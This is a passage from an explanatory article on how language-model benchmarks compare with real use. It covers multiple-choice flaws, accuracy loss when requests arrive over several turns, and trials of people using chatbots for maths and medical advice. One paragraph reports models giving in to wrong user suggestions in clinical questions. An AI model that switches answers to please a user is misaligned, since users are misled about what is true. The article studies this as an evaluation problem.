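The remaining proposals concern the questions. Teachers have written rules for good multiple-choice questions, such as keeping the options similar in style, which would have prevented the missing "J/K". Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong is probably faulty, so the method could help find mistakes in an answer key. Balepur and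 colleagues don't want to abandon multiple choice. They say that human or model judgments of open-ended replies are closer to real use but harder to reproduce and easier to game.

Raman and colleagues suggest letting the model reason about the question before it sees the options, then making it choose immediately. In their experiments, multiple-choice scores obtained this way predicted performance on written answers well. The method works less well for models that always reason before answering, because they start reasoning again once they see the options.

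All of these repairs still test a single reply to a single question, which nearly always has one correct answer. Answer matching also narrows the range of questions. When Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague to answer without their options, fewer than half of MMLU-Pro's questions remained, and law, psychology and history lost more than mathematics and physics. Their results don't apply to questions with several right answers, and they concede that tasks such as translation and summarisation need another method. Vague questions with many good answers are common in conversation. For example, a user might ask for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career without saying what the career is. The best reply might be to ask what they do for a living, but a single-turn test would have to mark that as a failure to answer.

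## What happens when a request is spread over several turns?

A request spread over several turns poses difficulties that a single-turn test doesn't include. The user who wanted five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career might get a list, then mention that they are a nurse, reject two of the ideas and ask for more like the third. Knowing their job may make much of the first list useless. The model needs its earlier reply to understand "the third", and it has to give the user's rejections priority over what it already wrote. If the user said at the start that they can't afford to retrain, every later list should respect that.

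### Cutting one question into pieces

Laban and Hayashi tested what happens when details arrive late. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that together carry the same information. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the last message, the obvious answer is three hours. A model that has already given that answer must discard it, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

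GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It was given all the pieces of the request and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The model under test wasn't told that details would come later. It could answer at every turn and was scored on its best attempt.

The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 600 instructions. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising about 20 documents. As a control, each model also received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. GPT-4.1's scores show the pattern:

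| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores averaged 95.1% of those on the original instruction when the models received the bulleted list, and 61% when they received one piece per turn.

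The control rules out information lost in the cutting, or wording too awkward to follow, as the cause of the drop. Its scores are high partly because Laban and Hayashi discarded instructions whose list version scored below 80% of the original. But all three conditions used the same instructions, so this selection can't explain the drop. The control doesn't show which feature of the conversation causes it. Possible causes are that the model has to respond before it has all the details, that it reads its own earlier replies, and that its user is a program.

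A smaller experiment suggests that extra turns alone do not lower performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole text at once. Each new sentence leaves the earlier translation almost unchanged, whereas in the snowball problem, the detail that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

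Laban and Hayashi had each model attempt each instruction ten times in each condition, so they could measure aptitude and unreliability separately. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. They concluded that performance fell mainly because the models became less reliable.

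That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of aptitude. Four of the six tasks are scored either 0 or 100, and the 90th percentile of ten such scores is 100 if at least two attempts succeed. A model that drops from ten successes to two would therefore show no loss of aptitude. The result does mean that a fresh attempt may well succeed, but a user who has only one conversation would find it hard to tell a 20% success rate from inability.

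Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed at about 30 points on split ones, even when the simulated user had the same setting. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How the conversations went wrong

In one conversation, the simulated user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Before learning what Andrew had baked, the model invented four kinds of pastry and estimated their calories. The user then explained that he had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, each with a third of the calories of the normal size, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450. The correct total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000. The model correctly calculated 40,000 for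 the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but never added them and gave 45,000 as its final answer.

In the Python and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that guessing early causes failure, because some problems may encourage both early guesses and mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested the effect of a model's earlier replies more directly by deleting them from split maths conversations. Performance partly recovered, so the model's own text must be part of the problem.

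The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. Telling GPT-4o in advance that details might be missing and that it could ask for them raised its average only from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Would a real user have rescued the conversation?

The simulated user was unusually passive, with instructions to be lazy, give minimal information, ask no questions and never reveal the same piece twice. A person who read "three hours" might have replied that the answer left out the melting, but the simulated user rarely corrected anything. Part of the 39% drop could therefore come from mistakes that the simulated user left uncorrected.

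Laban and Hayashi tested whether repeating earlier parts of a request would help. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 with one piece per turn. The score rose to 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces along with each new one. It was 76.6 when the conversation instead ended with a message that called the earlier answers wrong and listed every piece again. That message recovered only about half of the loss, even though it also gave the model an extra attempt. The researchers advise users to start a new chat and put everything into one message.

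Real users can also make a conversation harder. They forget to mention things, change their minds and give up, while every simulated conversation could eventually supply all the necessary details. Laban and Hayashi therefore think the drop is probably larger in real use. That is plausible, but experiments with people are needed to test how closely simulated users resemble real ones and whether real users' corrections outweigh the confusion they add.

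*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) added changes of mind to conversations that split a request over several turns. Accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user accepted a proposed change to the task, and by 8.1 points when the user rejected it, even though rejecting it left the original task in force. Most of the drop came from the extra discussion, since a discussion that added no new requirement lowered accuracy by about 4.4 points.

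*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real threads of patients' questions instead of simulated users, which makes the wording realistic. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, so the experiment lacks the control that made the snowball comparison informative.

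### Keeping track of what the user said

A conversation can also go wrong when the final request is complete. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a message from the user. The model writes only the final reply, so the benchmark is still static, although the model has to read the earlier turns. The conversations contain four kinds of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of replies that human raters passed at launch for three of the six leading models.

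| Difficulty | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction from the first message | Never suggest films with a UK rating of 15 or 18 | 58.6 | 34.3 | 14.3 |
| Using a fact mentioned earlier | Suggest desserts for a girlfriend with a nut allergy | 37.3 | 41.5 | 5.1 |
| Editing the right version | Return to the schedule from before the workshop's end time changed | 24.4 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
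| Standing by an earlier reply | Remind a user who wants to skip a step that they must register their e-reader | 45.5 | 34.1 | 13.6 |
| Average | | 41.4 | 37.2 | 12.5 |

Most of these requests have no single right answer, so each conversation comes with its own yes-or-no grading question, such as whether any of the desserts contain nuts. An LLM judge given this question agreed with human raters on about 94% of replies. A judge that read the whole conversation and applied general criteria agreed on only 37%, which is worse than random guessing. It presumably missed the same details as the models it was grading and passed many replies that the human raters had failed.

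The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues drafted the conversations with a program that tried to provoke mistakes, then kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. Leading models did fail in these ways, but the scores don't measure how often users encountered such failures. Longer conversations were not noticeably harder, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

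An exam question spread over several turns can also test whether a model gives in to the user. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the answer options from three clinical benchmarks over successive turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this lowered both accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions, by as much as 30% on average. Models that had first declined to answer switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so a switch was little evidence that the user was right.

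Some of these problems remain in more recent models. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Grok 4.5 kept track of the user's cat and recognised that lilies are toxic to cats, but then recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an out-of-date price after several revisions. Explicit rules seem easier to follow. *CAPITU* (2026) adds instructions over three turns in Portuguese, and Gemini 3 Flash followed all of them in 95% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 73%, but it got just 87% right on the first turn, so many of its mistakes were not memory failures.

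### Knowing when to stop explaining

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gives the right kind of reply. It draws on conversation analysis, the study of how people organise natural talk. In its example, a model explains the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, and the user replies "Got it." A suitable response is "Glad to help clarify!" Explaining the idea again would be accurate but out of place.

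The benchmark has 180 everyday examples, 180 that include a reference passage, and 360 more complex requests. Users correct their own question, say "never mind", or ask the model to repeat or rephrase something. Some leave out necessary details, and the model passes if it asks for them. An LLM judge classifies each reply, and fixed rules determine whether that kind of reply is acceptable. The judge's passes and fails agreed closely with a human annotator's (κ = 0.90).

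Small models did surprisingly well. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each scored 91.1% on the everyday examples, compared with 85.0% for Anthropic's much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. On complex requests, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B scored 78.1% and Haiku 75.6%. The gaps are only 11 of 180 examples and 9 of 360, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, the larger model's extra knowledge gave it no obvious advantage in managing a conversation. Nor does a high score show that a model has its facts right, because a reply of the right kind can pass even if its facts are wrong.

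### Has the drop shrunk?

Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy when instructions are split over several turns, with most of the improvement in programming. Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

Other experiments from 2026 also show that the problem remains. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, splitting a task lowered the average accuracy of eight models by 36.3 percentage points. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every version of the programming conversations, but models lost more on databases, software commands and maths. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, and they were smallest for summaries. *Lost in Conversation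 or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents doesn't remove the loss.

Smaller declines in other tests are harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different tasks, and the judge couldn't see some of the evidence from earlier turns, so the 6.1-point drop doesn't measure the effect of spreading a request over several turns.

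Single-turn scores can still be useful for comparing models, even when splitting a request over several turns causes a large drop in performance. Thirteen of the models Laban and Hayashi tested completed all six tasks, and they ranked in nearly the same order by average score whether the instruction arrived whole or in pieces. Only 7 of the 78 pairs changed places. This supports the defence that a test can rank models correctly without resembling real use.

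The defence is weaker for a single task or a group of similar models. On software commands, Cohere's Command A and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 98% with the original instruction, but when they received it one piece per turn, Command A scored 72.0% and Gemini scored 36.3%. *SCB* (2026) repeated the experiment with spoken conversations and found a reversal among older commercial systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio led on complete questions with 85.0% but scored 55.0% on split ones. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on complete questions but led those systems on split ones with 76.6%.

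## Do people get the right answer when they use a model that scores well alone?

In most of the multi-turn experiments, a program played the user and researchers graded the model's replies. People who consult an assistant care more about whether they end up with the right answer, which user-AI accuracy measures.

### Thirty questions and four early models

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, tested this with only 30 MMLU questions from five subjects. They recruited 342 crowd workers, who each answered half of a ten-question quiz alone and half with the help of one of four models. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo. Each model received only what the worker typed, not the question on the worker's screen.

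Workers got 69% of the questions right with TextDavinci, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and 48% with Davinci, which lacked that training. The training seems to have helped the workers a lot, although similar training later left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged.

The model that scored best alone wasn't always the most useful. On nutrition questions, the much smaller TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy alone, but workers did as well with it as with TextDavinci. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo did worst, yet workers did better with Jumbo. Each subject had only six questions, so chance could explain either result, and Lee and colleagues say such cases were the minority.

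Workers also learned how to prompt their model. One Davinci user found that typing "cancer is caused by..." worked better than asking what causes cancer, which makes sense for a model that only continues text. Users of TextBabbage increasingly added the answer options to their messages. A static benchmark gives every model the same prompt, so it can't measure how much results improve as people get used to a model.

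In another experiment, 350 workers solved crosswords with the same four models. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful on every puzzle, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one of the five, and on another they did worse with it. Fluent mistakes may be part of the reason. When one player asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States", although the winner was France. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for checking people's answers.

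### The same questions with and without a person

ChatBench, the larger study by Chang and colleagues, covers 396 MMLU questions: 228 in mathematics at three levels, 84 in physics and 84 about whether someone's behaviour is morally wrong. Chang and colleagues kept only questions that had passed the recheck by Gema and colleagues. They also ran OpenAI's o1 on the questions and checked by hand the ones it got wrong, so errors in the answer key can't explain much of what they found.

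The main study recruited 650 US workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Its main analyses were registered in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards. Each worker answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Workers earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

Half of the workers could consult the chatbot as soon as they saw a question. The other half had to answer alone first, then again with the chatbot's help. Comparing the two answers shows what the chatbot changed for the same person on the same question. But answering alone first could also change how people use the chatbot, since in real life they may go straight to it.

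Chang and colleagues measured AI-alone accuracy in two main ways. One was letter-only scoring after five solved examples. The other was free-text scoring, in which they gave the model the question and its options without any instructions, and GPT-4o read the reply to identify the chosen option. Free-text scoring is easier than the answer matching that Chandak and colleagues recommend, because the model still sees the options. Each model answered every question 50 times by each method.

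The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for workers who could use the chatbot straight away.

| Model and subject | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
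| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

The letter-only scores differed from user-AI accuracy by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. About half of the gap between MMLU and real use therefore came from the answer format, and researchers can remove that half without recruiting human participants. In elementary maths, Llama's score rose from 43% to 88% when it could write a normal reply, probably because it could then work through the problem before answering.

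The remaining ten-point gap doesn't always run in the same direction. GPT-4o's free-text scores were higher than its users' scores in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama's were close to its users' scores in maths but far lower in moral scenarios, where people knew more than the model did. A fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points, therefore wouldn't turn a free-text score into a user-AI score.

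When the models answered alone with free-text scoring, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points. Its lead shrank to 9 points among workers who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 among those who first answered on their own. A company might accept a loss of 5 points, but not 25, to run a small model on its customers' phones.

Workers who went straight to the chatbot did better with GPT-4o in all five subjects. This matches the benchmark's ranking, though two models so far apart are easy to rank correctly.

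Free-text scores were much worse at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, they correlated with user-AI accuracy at about 0.45. Each question had a limited number of human answers, so even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues estimated by simulation that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with a model had performed just like the model alone. A formula combining the model's score with people's unaided score reached only 0.55 to 0.63.

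### Where people lost the answer and where they found it

GPT-4o sorted the conversations by what the user asked and what the chatbot answered. Only 34% resembled the benchmark, meaning the user began with a near-copy of the question, the chatbot answered, and the user submitted that answer.

That share would probably have been higher if the researchers had let workers paste the question into the chat. They prevented pasting because people with a real question usually have it in their heads rather than on a screen. That reasoning fits someone wondering about mortgage rates better than a student with a worksheet. The free-text score may be the better guide for the student, since it measures how the model does when given the whole question at once.

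To find where errors came in, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times alone but that a user working with it then got wrong. In 36% of the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer but the user chose something else. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Llama gave the right answer in only 23% of its 116 cases. So most of these errors came from the model not giving the user the right answer, rather than from the user ignoring it.

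Many of these users had asked a related but different question, often leaving out necessary information. One maths question in the study asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. A user might ask only "What rounds to 500?" (an invented message), and the reply could be about rounding to the nearest ten, which would rule out all four options. Among the failed GPT-4o conversations, 69% did not begin with a near-copy of the question. That figure would have to be clearly lower among successful conversations to show that rewording caused the failures.

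Chang and colleagues also examined conversations in which users reached the right answer to questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the user the right answer, so something about the user's wording helped. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. Some users chose correctly even though the model's last answer was wrong, especially with Llama. A few of them must have guessed correctly by luck, since each question had four options.

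Overall, the chatbots helped much more often than they harmed. Among workers who answered twice, talking to the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and turned 10% of their right answers into wrong ones.

### How much does the person add?

People differ in how well they use a model, and an average over all users hides this. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The statistical model predicted people's answers clearly better with two abilities than with one. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.64 among the people who had answered the most questions alone, so the people who did best alone usually, but not always, did best with AI too.

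Weaker solvers gained the most, and access to a model reduced the gap in skill between people by about 59%. Riedl and Weidmann also scored users' messages for signs that the users were thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People who did this more got better results with AI but were no better at solving problems alone. The accuracy people reach with a model therefore depends on who is using it, and the same model could look better in a study of experienced users.

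Riedl and Weidmann also conclude that people with a model outperform the model alone, even GPT-4o, but this depends on how the model answers when alone. Their model-alone scores, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, match ChatBench's letter-only results. With free-text scoring, GPT-4o alone gets about 87% of the 396 questions right, compared with about 78% for people using it, so adding a person made its results worse. The conclusion holds up better for Llama, which scores about 64% alone with free-text scoring, below its users' 69% to 73%.

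The same problem affects the finding that people improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. If those questions were identified from letter-only scores, they would include many that the model can solve when it is allowed to write more than a letter. People could have improved on those questions by copying the model's answer.

### A randomised trial of medical advice

Mistakes about health can do much more harm than mistakes about rounding. Misjudging a sudden headache, for example, can be fatal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people decide what might be wrong and where to get care. Lead author Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

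Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they considered plausible, and their combined lists became the answer key for conditions. Because the scenarios were new, the models could not have memorised them.

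The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the UK's National Health Service site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose one of the five courses of action and named the conditions that had led them to it in their own words.

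When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the model users, with odds of naming a relevant condition that were 1.76 times as high. (If 33% of model users succeeded, that would mean about 46% of the control group.)

The models alone also had to name the conditions in free text, so multiple choice can't explain this gap. The scoring may explain part of it, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed five or six would have had a better chance of a match. But participants in the control group also had to write their answers, and they still did better than those who used a model.

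The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have scored 20%. Even without a user involved, models that could nearly always name a relevant condition often misjudged how urgently the person needed care, a weakness that a test of medical knowledge would not reveal.

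### How the diagnosis got lost

The conversations show how much of the loss happened before the model named a relevant condition and how much after. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

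On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, 26 points lower than when they were given the whole scenario. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in conversation, so more than half of the total loss came after a model had made a correct suggestion. In ChatBench, by contrast, most failures occurred because the model never gave the right answer. One likely reason for the difference is that a maths question has one answer, while a medical reply often lists several possibilities.

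Bean and colleagues found that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Participants couldn't reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones. A model's tone can make that harder, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

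The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation.

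The models also made mistakes. One reply focused too much on the words "Saudi Arabia", a minor detail of the scenario. In another conversation, a model gave a UK participant part of a US phone number and then recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

In the most worrying case, two people described the cinema headache to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such bleeding. A doctor would have asked about this, and GPT-4o could have done so too.

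*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the gap between how models perform alone and with users to people's difficulty in providing the necessary context, and therefore favours assistants that ask for it. Doctors call this taking a history, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of how much it contributes to diagnosis. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one they finally accepted. When a benchmark supplies the full case, the model doesn't have to gather this information.

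### Would an exam have predicted it?

Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on MedQA, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and tested each model on them after showing it five solved examples. The models mostly passed, with scores above 60%. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than participants' accuracy at naming conditions, and in 26 it was also higher than their accuracy at choosing a course of action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

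Across the scenarios, MedQA scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, which is a serious problem for using MedQA to judge where an assistant is safe. But some scenarios had very few exam questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, so one wrong answer could change a score by 10 to 17 points. Such noise weakens any correlation. The trial also included only three models, too few to test whether MedQA can rank a larger group by how much they help people.

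### Can a program stand in for the user?

Simulated users are appealing mainly because trials with people are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. They gave it a scenario and told it to use everyday language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms.

The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They also disagreed with one another far less than human participants did when given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

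The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship between the two groups' scores.

Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with their simulator, another GPT-4o model that received an MMLU question and wrote messages as a user would. It made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how many questions they would get right. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table compares the errors, in percentage points, of different ways of predicting user-AI accuracy on those test questions.

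| Prediction based on | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Before fine-tuning, scores from the simulated conversations correlated less with people's results than scores from the model's own free-text answers did, so adding a simulated user did not help predict which questions people would find hard. Fine-tuning on real conversations raised the correlation by 22 to 26 points and reduced the average error by more than a fifth. For Llama, however, the fine-tuned simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than that of the free-text score, which needs no human data.

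The test questions were new to the simulator, but the subjects, the two chatbots and the kind of participant were the same as in its training data. The simulator might do much worse at imitating people who describe a headache. To build a reliable simulator for medical advice, a developer would probably have to collect real conversations about medical problems first.

Simulated users can make a model look either better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated and real US users of AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. On the hardest tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. It is therefore hard to say whether Laban and Hayashi's simulated user exaggerated or understated the damage from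 splitting up a request.

### Old models, paid participants and assigned questions

Both studies have an obvious weakness, which is the age of their models. Participants in the medical trial held their conversations between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o is now far behind the leading assistants. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap between the model's score and the user's would only grow.

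Experiments in biology suggest that people can gain a lot from newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without specialist training answered difficult biology questions and completed coding tasks. Those with access to language models were over 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for those with only the ordinary internet. On one virology test, access raised the average score from 5.1% to 27.7%. Unlike the participants in the medical trial, people with access often came close to the models' own scores or beat them.

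The tasks may explain part of the difference. These biology questions are so specialised that a novice with a search engine has little chance of answering them, so a model can help a lot. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions with familiar symptoms, which a good health website covers well.

Results from practical work are more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices carried out complex tasks in a real laboratory. Those with access to models needed less time and fewer attempts for cell culture. But their confidence in the models' usefulness fell between the second and eighth weeks, while it rose among those without access. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people, who may not recognise a wrong reply or know what to ask next. It adds that more proficient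 novices might have benefited more from the same models.

Some tests of newer systems for medical advice use imitations of patients' messages instead of real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares exam-style questions with patient-style messages for five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The models did somewhat better on the patient-style messages (70.1%) than on the exam-style questions (63.6%). So an exam format can also make a model look worse than it is, as letter-only scoring did in ChatBench. But because researchers wrote the messages, the test doesn't show how the models do when a real patient forgets to mention an important symptom.

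The details in a message can still change the assistant's advice a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which the assistant advised patients in more than half of the emergencies to see someone within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the advice changed much more often when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. A worried person might well include such a remark, even though it is weak evidence about the illness.

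Paid participants may also try less hard than people with a real problem. Those in the medical trial earned £2.25 and were not ill. In two pilot studies by Chang and colleagues, a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by only about 3 points. That suggests their results don't depend much on small payments, but a 10-cent bonus motivates people far less than the fear of a brain haemorrhage. Low effort is also a poor explanation for why the control group did better in the medical trial, because its members were paid the same and had no more reason to try.

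Assigned questions could distort the results in either direction. Participants in the medical trial had to pick out the important symptoms from a page that also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history. Someone with a real headache knows where it hurts and can answer further questions about it. But real patients may be frightened or in too much pain to type clearly, and they don't have a doctor's written description of their symptoms. Google has since tried a chatbot with 98 real patients, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group.

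In University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, compares testing with users to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. The comparison is reasonable as far as the risks go, but developers replace their models every few months, while a medicine stays the same for years. Mahdi's trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and appeared in February 2026, whereas a static benchmark can produce a score on the day a model comes out. Repeating the trial with a newer model would also require new scenarios, because Bean and colleagues have published theirs online, where the scenarios could end up in training data, as MMLU's questions could.

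## Can a model grade open-ended answers reliably?

Open-ended requests have no answer key, but another model can grade the responses, so a test made of such requests can still produce a score on the day a model comes out. MT-Bench (2023), which is graded this way, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a fixed follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

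Some of the questions have a correct answer. One gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The follow-up asks for which x the function equals 0, so a model that got the first part right can reuse x = 2.

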